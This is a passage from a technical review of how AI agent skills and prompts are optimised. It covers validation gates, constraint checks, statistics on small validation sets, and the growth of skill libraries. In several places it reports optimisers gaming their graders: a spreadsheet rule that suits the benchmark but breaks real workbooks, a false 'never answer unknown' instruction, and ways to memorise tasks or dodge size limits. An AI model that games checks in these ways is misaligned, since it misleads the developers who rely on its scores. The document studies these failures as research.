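| ALFWorld | 83.6 | 91.8 | 95.5 | 2 | 1,321 |

On four of the six benchmarks (SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA, DocVQA and ALFWorld), a hand-written skill already brought most of the improvement. The optimised skills are short enough to read in a few minutes, and the rules that Yang and colleagues quote are general. The spreadsheet skill, for example, tells the agent to inspect the workbook's structure and to write calculated values instead of relying on Excel to recalculate formulas. A skill developed on one mathematics benchmark also improved results on another, but only by 1.3 to 3.7 points.

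Three of the headline scores may be somewhat inflated. With the default settings, GPT-5.5 scored 87.1 on SearchQA, 77.5 on SpreadsheetBench and 61.3 on LiveMath, but the main results are 87.3, 80.7 and 66.9. Each of these higher scores equals the best holdout score in the paper's trials of alternative settings on the same split. In those trials, a constant edit cap gave the first two scores and a cap of eight edits gave the third. If the team chose these settings by their holdout scores, it used the holdout set as a validation set, which would somewhat inflate the results. The team may instead have chosen them by validation scores. Either way, SkillOpt still leads on these three benchmarks, because the default settings also beat every competing method. Later repeated runs by other researchers raise separate doubts about large gains on some of the same benchmarks.

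### What the ablations can and cannot show

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures what changes. Yang and colleagues ran these with GPT-5.5 as both target and optimiser.

| Version | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| No cap on edits | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
| No buffer of rejected edits | 85.5 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| No optimiser notes | 85.1 | 75.7 | 58.1 |
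| No notes and no end-of-epoch guidance | 86.3 | 55.0 | 59.7 |

Every removal lowered every score, but many of the differences are small. Removing the buffer lowered the LiveMath score by 2.4 points, which is three questions. Another experiment in the paper, which tried batches of 40 tasks, 56 tasks and the full training set, suggests how much scores vary by chance. LiveMath has only 35 training tasks, so all three settings should be the same procedure, yet they scored 61.3, 56.5 and 53.2. Only the 22.5-point drop on SpreadsheetBench from removing notes and guidance is clearly too large to be explained by chance variation of that size.

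Every version in the table includes the gate. Yang and colleagues nevertheless list validation gating among the parts that the results are sensitive to, and the released software stops with an error if a user tries to turn the gate off. *Agentic Skill Optimization over Lie Algebroids* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It ran SkillOpt's loop once with the gate and once with every edit accepted, using eight training and eight validation questions in each run. The best validation score rose from 3 to 4 out of 8 in both runs, but there is too little data to favour either version.

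Yang and colleagues offer the small number of accepted updates as direct evidence that the gate is doing real work. But a gate would accept few updates even if it were choosing at random. The SearchQA configuration has 400 training tasks in batches of 40, which gives 40 ordinary candidates over four epochs. Suppose that all 40 were exactly as good as the starting skill and their scores differed only by luck. The nth score in a random sequence is the highest so far with probability 1/n, so the expected number of acceptances is

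1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/41 ≈ 3.3.

The gate accepted four updates. The gains on the holdout data show that at least some of these were good, but the count doesn't show whether the rejected updates were harmful.

### Avoiding harm or finding better prompts

A gate can stop a bad edit from replacing a good skill, and it can pick the best of several attempts. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tried to separate these two effects for prompts. They studied methods in which a language model criticises the answers, turns the criticism into advice about the prompt, and uses that advice to rewrite the prompt.

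Under the "naive" rule, each new prompt replaces the old one without a test. Under the "validated" rule, the optimiser writes several variants, scores them on 50 validation questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current prompt. In a comparison of the two rules, with three variants per round, the validated rule brought no significant improvement in any of eight configurations on each of three datasets. But each configuration had only five validated runs per dataset, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

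Melcer and colleagues then examined one setting in which validation had helped a lot, a set of puzzles about who is lying called Web of Lies. A second language model scored the answers during training. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout, and made 40 new runs with the naive rule and 15 runs for each number of variants from one to five.

With five variants per round, the validated rule beat the naive rule (p = 0.0014). If the rules were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 700 experiments. With one variant, the validated rule did not detectably beat the naive rule (p = 0.44). Performance also tended to rise with the number of variants (p = 0.0025). A gate can only block bad changes when it has one variant to test, but with five it can also find a better prompt among them. The researchers conclude that in this setting the benefit came mainly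 from the extra variants.

The comparison didn't detect an effect for one variant, but the variant may still have one. The comparison had an 83% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It also covered only one model and one kind of puzzle.

The same study shows that a gate can approve a false instruction because it raises the score. The section that mattered most in one of the best prompts told the model never to answer "unknown", because the puzzles always have definite answers. "Unknown" is sometimes the right answer, but so seldom in this dataset that the instruction helped. It would raise scores on both validation and holdout tasks from the same source. A reviewer, or a constraint check that the instructions are true, could reject it.

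SkillOpt tests one candidate per round, which resembles the condition in which Melcer and colleagues found no detectable benefit. But it keeps the best skill so far over many rounds, so it ends up selecting from many candidates, which is closer to the condition with five variants. The number of candidates may explain part of what Yang and colleagues credit to the gate's protection against harm.

Bad edits could do more lasting damage to a skill than to the prompts in the puzzle study. That study rewrote its prompts completely in each of ten rounds, so a later rewrite could easily remove a mistake. SkillOpt keeps the same document and makes small changes to it, so an unnoticed bad rule can stay there for dozens of rounds. Bad edits do occur, as the examples from Shen and colleagues and from Piao and colleagues showed. But the cap limits how much harm one round can do, which leaves less for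 the gate to prevent.

A fair test would run SkillOpt in three ways: accepting every candidate, gating one candidate per round, and gating the best of five. Each version would need several runs, with the final skill scored on holdout tasks. Comparing the first two would measure the harm the gate prevents, and comparing the last two would measure the value of the extra candidates.

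## How Hermes Agent checks constraints on very small datasets

Hermes Agent is an open-source AI agent from the company Nous Research that stores its skills as files. A companion repository, hermes-agent-self-evolution, contains a program that rewrites the skills with GEPA. The program runs separately from the agent and proposes its result to the developers as a change to the agent's files. Nous Research's *Curator* describes a separate background process by which the live agent maintains its own skills. This process archives skills the agent has long stopped using and suggests merging near-duplicates.

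The optimiser's rules rely heavily on constraint checks, and its data plan has only about five validation tasks for each skill.

### What exists and what is planned

Nous Research planned five phases. The first four would optimise skills, tool descriptions, sections of the system prompt and the agent's code, in that order, and the fifth would build a pipeline to run all of this continuously. *Hermes Agent’s self-improvement narrative is not supported by the current codebase* (2026), an independent review by theorydelta, found that only the first phase had shipped by 31 May 2026. The repository's last commit was from 29 March. The rules for tool descriptions and tool parameters were therefore requirements for an optimiser that did not yet exist.

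The engine planned for the code phase already exists as an optional skill called Darwinian Evolver. In the skill's documentation, Nous Research instructs developers to write an evaluator that returns two lists of failures, one that the optimiser may learn from and one that is held out.

theorydelta also found no published measurement of Hermes Agent before and after optimisation. People in community discussions cite a gain of 40%, which the review traces, as the most plausible origin, to research results for GEPA itself. The review rates its own confidence as medium. Without a measurement, the case for the checks rests on which faults each would catch.

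### Why cheap checks should come first

Measuring the length of a file takes a fraction of a second. A rollout can take minutes and many calls to a model. Suppose check A costs a and rejects a share r_A of candidates, check B costs b and rejects a share r_B, and the two reject independently. If A runs first, the average cost per candidate is a + (1 − r_A)·b, because only the survivors go on to B. If B runs first, it is b + (1 − r_B)·a. Running A first is cheaper when

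a / r_A < b / r_B.

A length check that costs 0.01 cents and rejects one candidate in ten has a ratio of 0.1 cents. Five rollouts that together cost 50 cents and reject half the candidates have a ratio of 100 cents. The length check would still belong first if it rejected only one candidate in a thousand, because its ratio would then be 10 cents.

Early rejection also reduces the winner's curse. If the length check removes 12 of 20 equally good candidates before scoring, the highest score among the remaining 8 will overstate that candidate's quality by about 1.42 standard deviations instead of 1.87.

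Developers who use GEPA must either build these checks into its search or apply them to the winning skill. If they check only the winning skill, GEPA may spend its whole budget refining one that is too long to use.

### Limits and penalties

A team could subtract points from the score of an overlong skill instead of rejecting it. The optimiser would then choose the candidate with the highest value of

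score − λ × (kilobytes above the limit),

where λ is the price of an extra kilobyte. With five validation tasks, one more pass adds 20 points. If λ is 2 points, a single lucky pass pays for ten extra kilobytes. A hard limit has no such price, so luck on the tasks cannot buy an exception.

A hard limit can reject good candidates when the check itself is wrong. theorydelta describes a possible example in the live agent. A guard screens new skills the agent writes and should ask the user about doubtful ones. According to an open bug report, it treats "ask" as a refusal, so the agent silently loses those skills. theorydelta notes that the fault may affect only some configurations. A team that logs every rejection with its reason would at least notice a check that rejects too much.

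Penalties suit preferences, such as favouring shorter skills. A hard limit gives the optimiser no reason to cut a skill from 14 KB to 8 KB if both sizes are under the limit.

### One candidate and seven checks

Suppose the optimiser proposes a new version of a spreadsheet skill and a new description of the tool that reads workbooks. The skill has grown from 11 KB to 16 KB. One of its new rules is to write totals into the workbook as plain numbers instead of formulas.

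The candidate skill fails the size check because it exceeds the 15 KB limit. The optimiser removes some worked examples and resubmits it at 14 KB. The new tool description has 460 characters, under the limit of 500. These limits stop the optimiser from solving every failure by adding text, which would leave less room for the user's own data and raise the cost of each request. Tool descriptions need the tighter limit because the model typically receives all of them with every request, whether or not it uses the tools.

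The limit for skills is much stricter than the agent's own. In its guide for skill authors, Nous Research sets a maximum of 100,000 characters and says that existing skills are about 8,000 to 14,000 characters long. A skill at the top of that range can grow by only about 7% during optimisation.

A size limit does not prevent memorisation on a dataset this small. Ten training tasks with their answers, at 100 words each, take up about 6 KB. The optimiser could add all of them to an 8 KB skill without exceeding the limit. If the limit counts only the main file, the optimiser could also move text into a supporting file.

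**Tool parameters.** The workbook tool accepts a file path and a sheet name. A program compares the parameters before and after the change, finds no difference, and passes the candidate. This protects other code that calls the tool, and it keeps the model from learning to send arguments that the tool will reject. But the comparison doesn't check whether the tool's description is accurate. If the new description said the tool can also read a selected range of cells, the parameters would still match, and the agent would try to use an option that doesn't exist.

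A candidate must pass every test in the agent's test suite. This check matters most for changes to code, where an edit in one place can break a feature elsewhere. But the tests mainly check the program itself, and a bad sentence in a skill rarely makes a program crash. The spreadsheet candidate passes every test, but that is little evidence that its new rule on totals is a good one.

Faulty code can also pass its tests. Many tests replace a real component, such as a remote server, with a simple imitation called a mock. The agent's development guide, *Hermes Agent*, warns that mocks hide faults in how components work together, and it requires tests of the real path for changes that involve files, networks or security. It also advises against tests that require a value to stay as it is now. For instance, a test that checks the exact wording of a tool description would fail whenever that wording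 was improved. An optimiser that rewrites code would also need to be prevented from editing the tests.

The development guide requires the system prompt to stay identical, byte for byte, throughout a conversation. A model provider can store its processing of the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when the next request begins with the same text. Even a small change near the beginning forces the provider to process everything after it again. If the agent switched to the new spreadsheet skill in the middle of a long conversation, the user could pay again for text the model had already processed. The agent might also follow one set of rules for the first half of a workbook and another for the second.

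This requirement concerns the release of a candidate, not its text. Developers can test it by comparing the prompt at successive turns of a conversation. The spreadsheet candidate passes if only new conversations load it. But conversations already under way then keep the old skill, even if the new version fixes a serious fault.

**Original purpose.** An optimiser can raise a score by narrowing a skill to the kinds of task in its dataset. If all the validation workbooks contain sales figures, a general spreadsheet skill might gradually become a skill for sales reports. Counting characters cannot detect this, so a person or a language model has to compare the original skill with the optimised one, and different judges may disagree.

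The comparison should be with the original skill rather than the previous version, because many small changes can add up to a large one. The spreadsheet candidate still covers all kinds of workbook, so it passes.

The agent attempts the five validation tasks with each version and solves four with the candidate and three with the incumbent. The grader compares the values in the cells, so it accepts a total written as a plain number.

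Nous Research's rules forbid the pipeline from changing the agent directly. Instead, it opens a pull request, a proposed change that developers can review before they adopt it. A reviewer reads the rule about totals, sees that the totals will no longer update when a user corrects a sales figure, and sends the candidate back. SkillOpt's optimiser wrote a similar rule for SpreadsheetBench, where it suits the benchmark's grader.

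Human review comes last because it takes more of a person's time than any other check, and only the winning candidate needs it. Reviewers are best at catching faults visible in the text. They are unlikely to predict that a harmless-looking sentence will make the agent skip a step, and a long series of pull requests can lead them to approve changes too quickly.

The seven checks don't cover some failures. According to another open bug report that theorydelta cites, the live agent often ignores a relevant skill unless the user asks for it by name. A validation run that loads the skill automatically would not detect this problem, so an improved skill could pass validation and still often go unused.

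### Where the examples come from

The plan calls for about 10 training, 5 validation and 5 to 10 holdout examples per skill. A language model can read the skill file and invent tasks, each with a description of a good answer. The pipeline can also extract tasks from records of past sessions, or people can write examples by hand.

Generated examples are the easiest to get, since a new skill has no past sessions. But they reflect the assumptions in the skill file they are generated from. If the spreadsheet skill is written for workbooks with headings in the first row, the model will probably generate workbooks laid out that way. The skill will do well on them and still fail on a user's workbook that starts with a logo and two blank lines. If the skill contains an error, the description of a good answer may repeat it, and the grader will mark down a candidate that corrects it.

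A holdout set does not expose this problem when the same generator produced the training, validation and holdout tasks. Even if the optimiser has never seen the holdout tasks, they miss the same kinds of case as the others. The generator may also write several versions of one task, and a random split can put them in different sets. Lumer and colleagues avoided a similar problem by assigning each topic to only one set, and a team could do the same with groups of similar generated tasks.

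Past sessions contain real user requests, including some with badly formatted workbooks. They rarely come with a correct answer, so a person or a model must judge the attempts. They may also contain private data, which the team has to remove before an optimiser reads it and perhaps copies it into a skill. Hand-written examples can cover rare and difficult cases, but they take the most work.

With so few examples, hand-written and real tasks are best used in the holdout set. Generated tasks are safer in training, where a mistaken assumption can still lead to a bad edit, but later checks may catch it.

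### What five validation tasks can decide

The spreadsheet candidate won by four tasks to three. Suppose that it is in truth no better than the incumbent, and that each solves 60% of all spreadsheet tasks. If the results are independent, the probability that either version solves exactly k of five tasks is

P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(5−k),

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from five. For k from 0 to 5, this gives 0.010, 0.077, 0.230, 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. The two versions tie if both solve the same number, and the sum of the squares of these probabilities is 0.252. The remaining 0.748 divides equally between them, so the candidate scores strictly higher with probability 0.374. More than a third of such useless candidates would look like improvements.

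Scoring both versions on the same tasks helps a little. If their results on a task have a correlation of 0.5, ties become more common and the probability falls to 31%. Adding candidates makes the problem worse. With ten equally good candidates and independent results, the chance that at least one solves all five tasks is 55%.

The table shows how often a candidate would score strictly higher than an incumbent with a 60% success rate, again assuming independent results. The figures for 24 and 120 tasks use a normal approximation.

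| Validation tasks | Candidate 10 points worse | Equally good | Candidate 10 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26% | 37% | 50% |
| 24 | 20% | 44% | 72% |
| 120 | 5% | 47% | 94% |

With five tasks, the gate accepts a clearly better candidate half the time and a clearly worse one a quarter of the time. With 120 tasks, it usually accepts the better one and rejects the worse one. The acceptance rate for changes that make no difference (middle column) also rises, because ties become rarer. A larger validation set keeps the apparent gains from these changes small, but doesn't by itself stop the loop from accepting them. Preventing that means requiring candidates to win by a minimum margin.

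Five tasks are enough to detect a candidate that breaks a skill outright. If the success rate fell from 60% to 10%, the candidate would score higher than the original skill only about 1% of the time.

When the incumbent's success rate is high, even a better candidate may be unable to outscore it. An incumbent that solves 90% of tasks has a 59% chance of solving all five in the validation set, which is the maximum score.

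### Two studies of split size

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, shows how much a test on 24 examples can miss. Three agents built on the same model, in the roles of sceptic, advocate and domain expert, judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Ji used a search inspired by GEPA to rewrite their prompts. The agents solved 15 of the 24 development examples with the original prompts. They solved 16 when only the sceptic's prompt was changed, and 16 when only the domain expert's was changed.

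On 120 holdout examples, the original prompts scored 53.3%. The version with the new sceptic scored 59.2%, and the version with the new domain expert did worse than the original, at 50.8%. These two versions had previously tied. The 8.3-point gap between them is equivalent to two examples in a set of 24, or less than half an example in a set of five.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two versions. Ji reports that the version with the new sceptic solved every holdout example that any of the seven rewritten versions solved. It therefore solved ten examples that the version with the new domain expert failed, and failed none that the other version solved. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 0.002, or about 0.04 after correcting for the 21 possible pairs among seven versions.

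The evidence that the new sceptic beats the original prompts is weaker. The gain was 5.8 points, but the original prompts' score varied by about 3.3 points between repeated runs, and the result was no longer statistically significant after Ji corrected for testing seven versions. On a second set of 120 examples, the gain was 5 points. So even 120 holdout examples leave some doubt about a worthwhile improvement.

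The other study, *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), optimised both a skill and the instructions for how the optimiser edits it. It varied the size of the validation set, which held either 10% or 25% of the tasks in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores.

| Share of tasks used for training | Holdout score with 10% for validation | Holdout score with 25% for validation |
|---|---|---|
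| 5% | 87.7 | 89.7 |
| 10% | 88.7 | 93.0 |
| 15% | 90.6 | 93.0 |

The larger validation set gave better results each time, by 2.0, 4.3 and 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues say this is because the agent already solves most ALFWorld tasks, so a small validation set contains too few failures for the optimiser to learn from. But in their published algorithm, the optimiser diagnoses failures from the training set and uses the validation set to score candidates, so less noisy selection is a more natural explanation for most of the effect. A larger set also makes it less likely that the incumbent has a perfect score, which no candidate can beat.

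The gains are uncertain. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison. They describe a common holdout set, but the percentages don't fit a single set. The scores in the middle column match 93, 94 and 96 successes out of 106 tasks. The unrounded score behind the 4.3-point gain, 92.96%, is impossible with 106 tasks but matches 66 out of 71. Part of the difference may therefore come from easier holdout tasks. With sets of this size, a gain of 4.3 points is about one standard error.

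### How many tasks a team needs

The number of holdout tasks needed depends on the smallest improvement the team wants to detect. Suppose the current skill solves 60% of tasks, the candidate solves 70%, and their results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The team would need about 180 holdout tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting half that improvement would take roughly four times as many. The team can use fewer tasks for validation if it accepts some wrong choices, but 5 is too few for choosing between skills of similar quality.

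Hermes Agent's planned holdout set is too small to confirm an improvement of this kind. Suppose the incumbent solves six of ten holdout tasks. Even if a candidate solves the other four and still solves the first six, a two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.125. A team with only 20 to 25 examples can still use them to find broken skills and to give a reviewer attempts to read, but it needs to collect more tasks to claim a gain.

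## What happens when a skill library grows without checks

Some agents write new skills after each batch of tasks and add them to a shared library used for all later tasks. A faulty skill can then cause failures in tasks other than the one that produced it. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) found that 43.3% of the agent's recorded skill calls in a run on the image editor GIMP fetched a skill from a different task.

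### Five rounds of growth

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a skill library grow for five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks graded by a program. In each round, the agent attempted 50 of the tasks with the whole library in its prompt, and the model Hy3 turned those attempts into new skills. One version added every new skill, while the other added only those that passed a gate. With only three hand-written skills, the agent scored 46%.

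| Round | Skills, no gate | Score, no gate | Skills, gate | Score, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

These are training scores, because they come from the same 50 tasks that produced the skills. Overfitting would raise them, so it can't explain the fall after round 3. The new skills must have misled the agent, conflicted with one another or crowded its prompt.

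The fall from 31 solved tasks to 25 is less certain than it looks in the table, because a simple test that treats the two rounds as independent gives a p-value of about 0.2. The final gap between the two versions is larger, at 11 tasks, with a p-value of about 0.02. Shang and colleagues concede that single rounds prove little and rely on the shape of the two curves, but they report only one evolution run for each version. The peak may also have come in round 2, at 68 skills, because their scores for easy, medium and hard tasks add up to 31 solved tasks in round 2 and 30 in round 3, the reverse of the totals they report.

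### How faults outlive the skill that introduced them

If M is the library after a round, S the set of new skills and G the gate, the library grows as

M_r = M_{r−1} ∪ G(S_r), where S_r depends on M_{r−1}.

Without a gate, every new skill enters the library. The model writes new skills from attempts that the old skills influenced, so a fault in one skill can carry over into later ones. In one example, a faulty skill about conflicts in git, a program that tracks versions of code, led to two more skills in the next round, one on merging and one on rebasing. Deleting the original left both in place, and the agent went on to fail four of seven git tasks. The example illustrates the mechanism but does not measure its effect, because we do not know how many tasks the agent would have failed without those two skills.

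Shang and colleagues then tried to repair the library of 179 skills. Removing the 8 skills they had identified as sources of harm raised the score from 50% to 52%, a gain of one task. Also removing the descendants of those skills raised it to 56.7%, still below the peak. They conclude that the damage is irreversible and that a gate must stop faulty skills before they enter the library.

That conclusion is too strong. Restoring a saved copy of the library from round 3 would bring back the 62% version at once, though it would lose any good skills added since. Also, 171 skills remained in the prompt after the 8 were removed, so the low score could partly reflect the amount of text. Removing similar numbers of randomly chosen skills would help separate the two explanations.

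Other studies suggest that size alone need not cause a decline. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), scores rose as the library grew and levelled off near 200 skills, but those skills came from human-made material and the agent consulted them through a wiki. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that agents chose the right skill less often when the library grew from 1 skill to 10, mostly because they used no skill, but that growth from 10 to 30 made little difference.

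### A gate before the library

Shang and colleagues call their gate Verifier-as-Gatekeeper. It hides each new skill from the agent until the skill has passed three individual tests and one joint test.

1. A program checks that the skill has the required fields, such as a name and a trigger condition.
2. The agent attempts 14 separate tasks with and without the skill. The skill passes if the success rate does not fall.
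3. A language model reads the skill once and looks for invented facts, unsafe operations and contradictions with existing skills.
4. The program combines the survivors. It starts with an empty set, adds the skill with the largest estimated gain on the same 14 tasks, and continues only while the joint score rises. It averages three replays for each joint score.

The joint test checks for skills that are harmless alone but conflict when the agent follows both. For instance, one skill might have the agent write its results to a temporary folder, while another has it clear that folder before finishing.

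Shang and colleagues call the 14 tasks a holdout set, but the gate uses them to choose skills, so they are validation tasks. With only 14 tasks, a skill that lowered the true success rate from 60% to 50% would still pass about 37% of the time with one replay and about 21% of the time with three, assuming independent results.

The gate also takes more compute than Shang and colleagues imply. They say that the replay in step 2 needs no calls to a language model, but the agent that makes the attempts is a language model. The ungated library gained 33 to 38 skills per round. Testing 35 candidates once each would take 490 attempts, compared with the 150 the agent makes on the 50 training tasks. The gate saves part of this compute later, because the agent uses fewer tokens per attempt with a smaller library. In round 5, it used 0.94 million tokens per attempt with the gated library and 1.19 million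 with the ungated one.

Leaving out the replay lowered the final score from 72% to 62%, the largest loss from removing any one part. Without the joint test, the library grew to 58 skills and the score fell to 64%. Removing the language model's review lowered the score by 4 points (two tasks), and removing the format check lowered it by 2 points (one task).

*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the replay matters more than the review. The study compared attempts that used a particular skill with attempts at the same task that used no skill or a similar one. Of the 125 failures it attributed to the skill, only 2 involved a skill that did not apply to the task. In 86, the skill was relevant but led the agent to do a required part of the task wrongly or not at all. For example, the sample code in one skill let users adjust several search settings but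 not the choice of model, and the agent that followed it left out the model setting the task required. A reviewer who checked only whether the skill was relevant would have approved it.

### Results on unseen tasks and other models

The remaining 25 Terminal-Bench tasks form a proper holdout set. On these, Hy3 solved 8 tasks with the hand-written skills and 11 with the gated library, a gain of 12 percentage points, which is less than half the 26-point gain on the training tasks. Shang and colleagues then gave the same library to four other models without evolving it further. Each solved two to four more tasks than with the hand-written skills. GPT-5.4, for instance, went from 11 to 14. All five models improved, but they were all tested on the same 25 tasks.

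This comparison leaves out the ungated library, so the study shows that the gated library helps on unseen Terminal-Bench tasks, but not that it helps more than the ungated one.

The only comparison of the two libraries on a full set of unseen tasks uses another benchmark, InterCode NL2Bash, in which the agent translates 200 written requests into single shell commands. The agent scored 57.5% with the hand-written skills, 65.5% with the ungated library and 69.0% with the gated one. The gated library's 3.5-point lead amounts to seven tasks, which is less than one standard error if the two results are independent. The ungated library was reportedly ruined by round 5, yet it still scored 8 points higher than the hand-written skills. Shang and colleagues suggest that faults do less harm here because short tasks use few skills.

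### What a fresh agent reveals

The replay in Verifier-as-Gatekeeper records whether a skill changes the score. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) also examines how agents use the skill. It develops one skill for one kind of task and does not maintain a library, but a library could apply the same tests to each new entry.

An author agent has four agents attempt a training task, each with a different strategy. It compares the successes with the failures and writes a skill. Four fresh agents then attempt the task with the skill installed. They have not seen the author's reasoning or working files, so they depend on what the skill contains. The author revises the skill where it misled them or left something out.

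Some of these faults can't show up in the author's own attempts. A skill for removing identifying details from research papers described the right method, but its author had not packaged a helper script that the method needed. Success rose from 20% to 100% once the revised skill included the script. Another skill, for planning household actions, had correct instructions, but its description did not prompt agents to open it, so they wrote their plans by hand in a format that the grader rejected. A new description raised success from 0% to 100%, but it also named the benchmark task, so it may work less well on similar tasks elsewhere.

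After each revision, an auditor checks the skill in a new session. It sees the skill, the training data and the scored attempts, but not the author's reasoning or the tasks used for the final evaluation. Most of its nine checks look for overfitting, such as file names or values copied from the training task, scripts that assume a particular column, and rules that no attempt supports. Two others test whether agents are likely to use the skill's main script and whether they did. The auditor rejects a skill if the script is buried beneath background text, or if no agent ran it and most attempts failed, which Zhang and colleagues call silent bypass. The next revision then tries to fix the fault that led to the rejection.

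On 83 SkillsBench tasks with new data, agents scored 56.9% with these skills, 43.6% with human-written skills and 29.9% with none. Developing and evaluating a skill cost $3.92 per task on average. Agents scored 48.2% with skills from a single round of writing, so the second round, which began by having fresh agents use the skill, added 8.7 points. Both versions included the auditor, so the experiment doesn't show how much the auditor contributes.

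Fresh agents and auditors can also miss a fault when they see only training tasks. One skill, developed on a medical form, told agents to leave a field empty if the case description did not mention it. The final task was a court form that required agents to tick "no" for such fields. Agents without a skill passed all four attempts, but agents with the skill failed all five.

### Constraints for a shared library

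*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared 18 combinations of agent, benchmark and skill library with the same agents without skills. The libraries turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures, and every library broke at least two tasks. Each task was run only once per condition, so some of these changes are due to chance.

*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) directly tested a rule against regressions on an agent that works with electronic health records. The system runs each candidate edit on up to 36 earlier training tasks, half of which the agent had solved and half of which it had failed. It accepts an edit only if the edit fixes more tasks than it breaks, compared with a new run of the current library, and does not increase the number of failures among the previously solved tasks. The second condition limits only the number of failures, so an edit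 can still break one previously solved task if it restores another.

With the full rule, the agent scored 88.8% on holdout tasks. It scored 81.8% without the limit on regressions, and 80.2% when the gate checked only previously failed tasks. When it accepted every edit, it scored 63.5% with four proposals per batch and 40.1% with one, about the same as the 40.6% it scored with no skills. With three runs per variant, the large loss from removing the gate is convincing, but the 7-point loss from removing the regression limit is less so. The tests took about 411 attempts for every batch of 48 training tasks.

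Re-running only the tasks that use a changed skill can save money, but it misses some regressions. In *GraphSkillAA*, Shang, Ge and Guo (2026) retest the tasks most likely to be affected, then check the merged library on all the tasks available for updating. They found regression rates of 3.0% to 9.9% among the tasks outside the first retest. One possible explanation, from Tank and Nama, is that an agent sees every skill's description even if it never opens the skill. They attribute 14 of the 81 regressions on one benchmark to descriptions alone.

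The evidence for requiring that new skills not conflict with existing ones is indirect. In Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, removing the joint test lowered performance by 8 points. This fits the idea that skills can conflict even when each is acceptable on its own, but the version without the test also had 21 more skills in its prompt, which may explain some of the loss. The language model's review contributed 4 points, but it checked for invented facts and unsafe advice as well as contradictions, so the gain can't be attributed to catching conflicts alone.

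None of these studies compared a library that records where each skill came from with one that doesn't. In GRASP, each skill carries a note of the failure that prompted it, the score that justified it and the skill it replaced. *SkillWiki* (2026) describes a system that also records dependencies and past versions. A useful record has to show which earlier skills the author drew on when writing a new one. Listing every skill in the prompt at the time would not be enough, because the prompt in the ungated library contained all earlier skills, so every later skill would count as a descendant of any faulty one.

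Shang, Xu and colleagues ran one test of removing a change along with everything built on it, which recovered 5 points more than removing the change alone. In GraphSkillAA, if an edit adds a rule and a link from it to another rule, the system keeps or removes the rule and the link together. Scores fell by an average of 4.9 points across six settings without the gate that retests these groups. That experiment removed the tests as well as the group-by-group undo, so it can't show how much the undo contributes.

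## How PACE tests a change before accepting it

An optimisation loop may test candidates hundreds of times on the same validation tasks, and the usual rule is to keep any candidate that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and keeping whichever reach significance. PACE (Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation), released in June 2026, instead uses a statistical test that limits the chance of accepting a useless candidate.

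### Why false acceptances accumulate

Suppose a spreadsheet skill solves 60% of tasks, and the optimiser keeps proposing edits that make no real difference. On 40 validation tasks, such an edit outscores the current version about 44% of the time, if the two versions' results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. If the loop rescores both versions in each round and the random variation is independent between rounds, it has a 94% chance of accepting at least one useless edit within five rounds. A conventional significance test would allow a 5% error rate for a single comparison, and a careful analyst would lower that before running many comparisons. The usual rule neither sets such a limit nor adjusts for the number of comparisons.

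A loop that stores the incumbent's score, as SkillOpt does, accepts fewer useless edits, because each lucky score is harder to beat. But in both kinds of loop, later candidates depend on earlier validation results, which can inflate scores far more than picking the luckiest of several unrelated candidates.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions, where entrants submit answers and see how well they match hidden ones. The attacker submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 52.6% by luck, but the majority vote would score about 61%. On new questions, both would score 50%. Each kept submission matches the hidden answers slightly more often than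 chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. A skill optimiser can do the same by accident if it combines edits that each raised the validation score by luck.

Ordinary data analysis can have the same effect without an attacker. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 random variables and random labels for 20,000 examples, half for training and half for checking. They kept 500 variables that appeared to predict the label in both halves and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both halves, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data.

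### Older remedies and their costs

A team that plans to test 100 candidates can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides its 5% error allowance by 100 and requires each candidate to reach significance at the 0.05% level. If the team counts only tasks on which the two versions' results differ, a candidate would need 11 straight wins instead of 5. The team has to know the number of tests in advance, which it doesn't if the loop has no fixed end.

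The correction must also account for every candidate the loop could have produced, because each sequence of acceptances and rejections can lead to a different next candidate. Over 20 rounds, that makes 2²⁰ − 1, or about a million, possible candidates. With 40 validation tasks, the Hoeffding margin grows from 29 points for 20 unrelated candidates to 47 points for a million. If the optimiser also sees every validation score, the margin grows to 96 points, which guarantees almost nothing.

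Using fresh tasks in every round removes the dependence, because the new tasks cannot have influenced the candidate. According to Dwork and colleagues, this was the only known safe approach before their work. But 100 rounds with 40 tasks each would require 4,000 tasks with reliable graders. Fresh tasks also don't reduce the number of tests, so the usual rule would still accept about 44% of useless edits.

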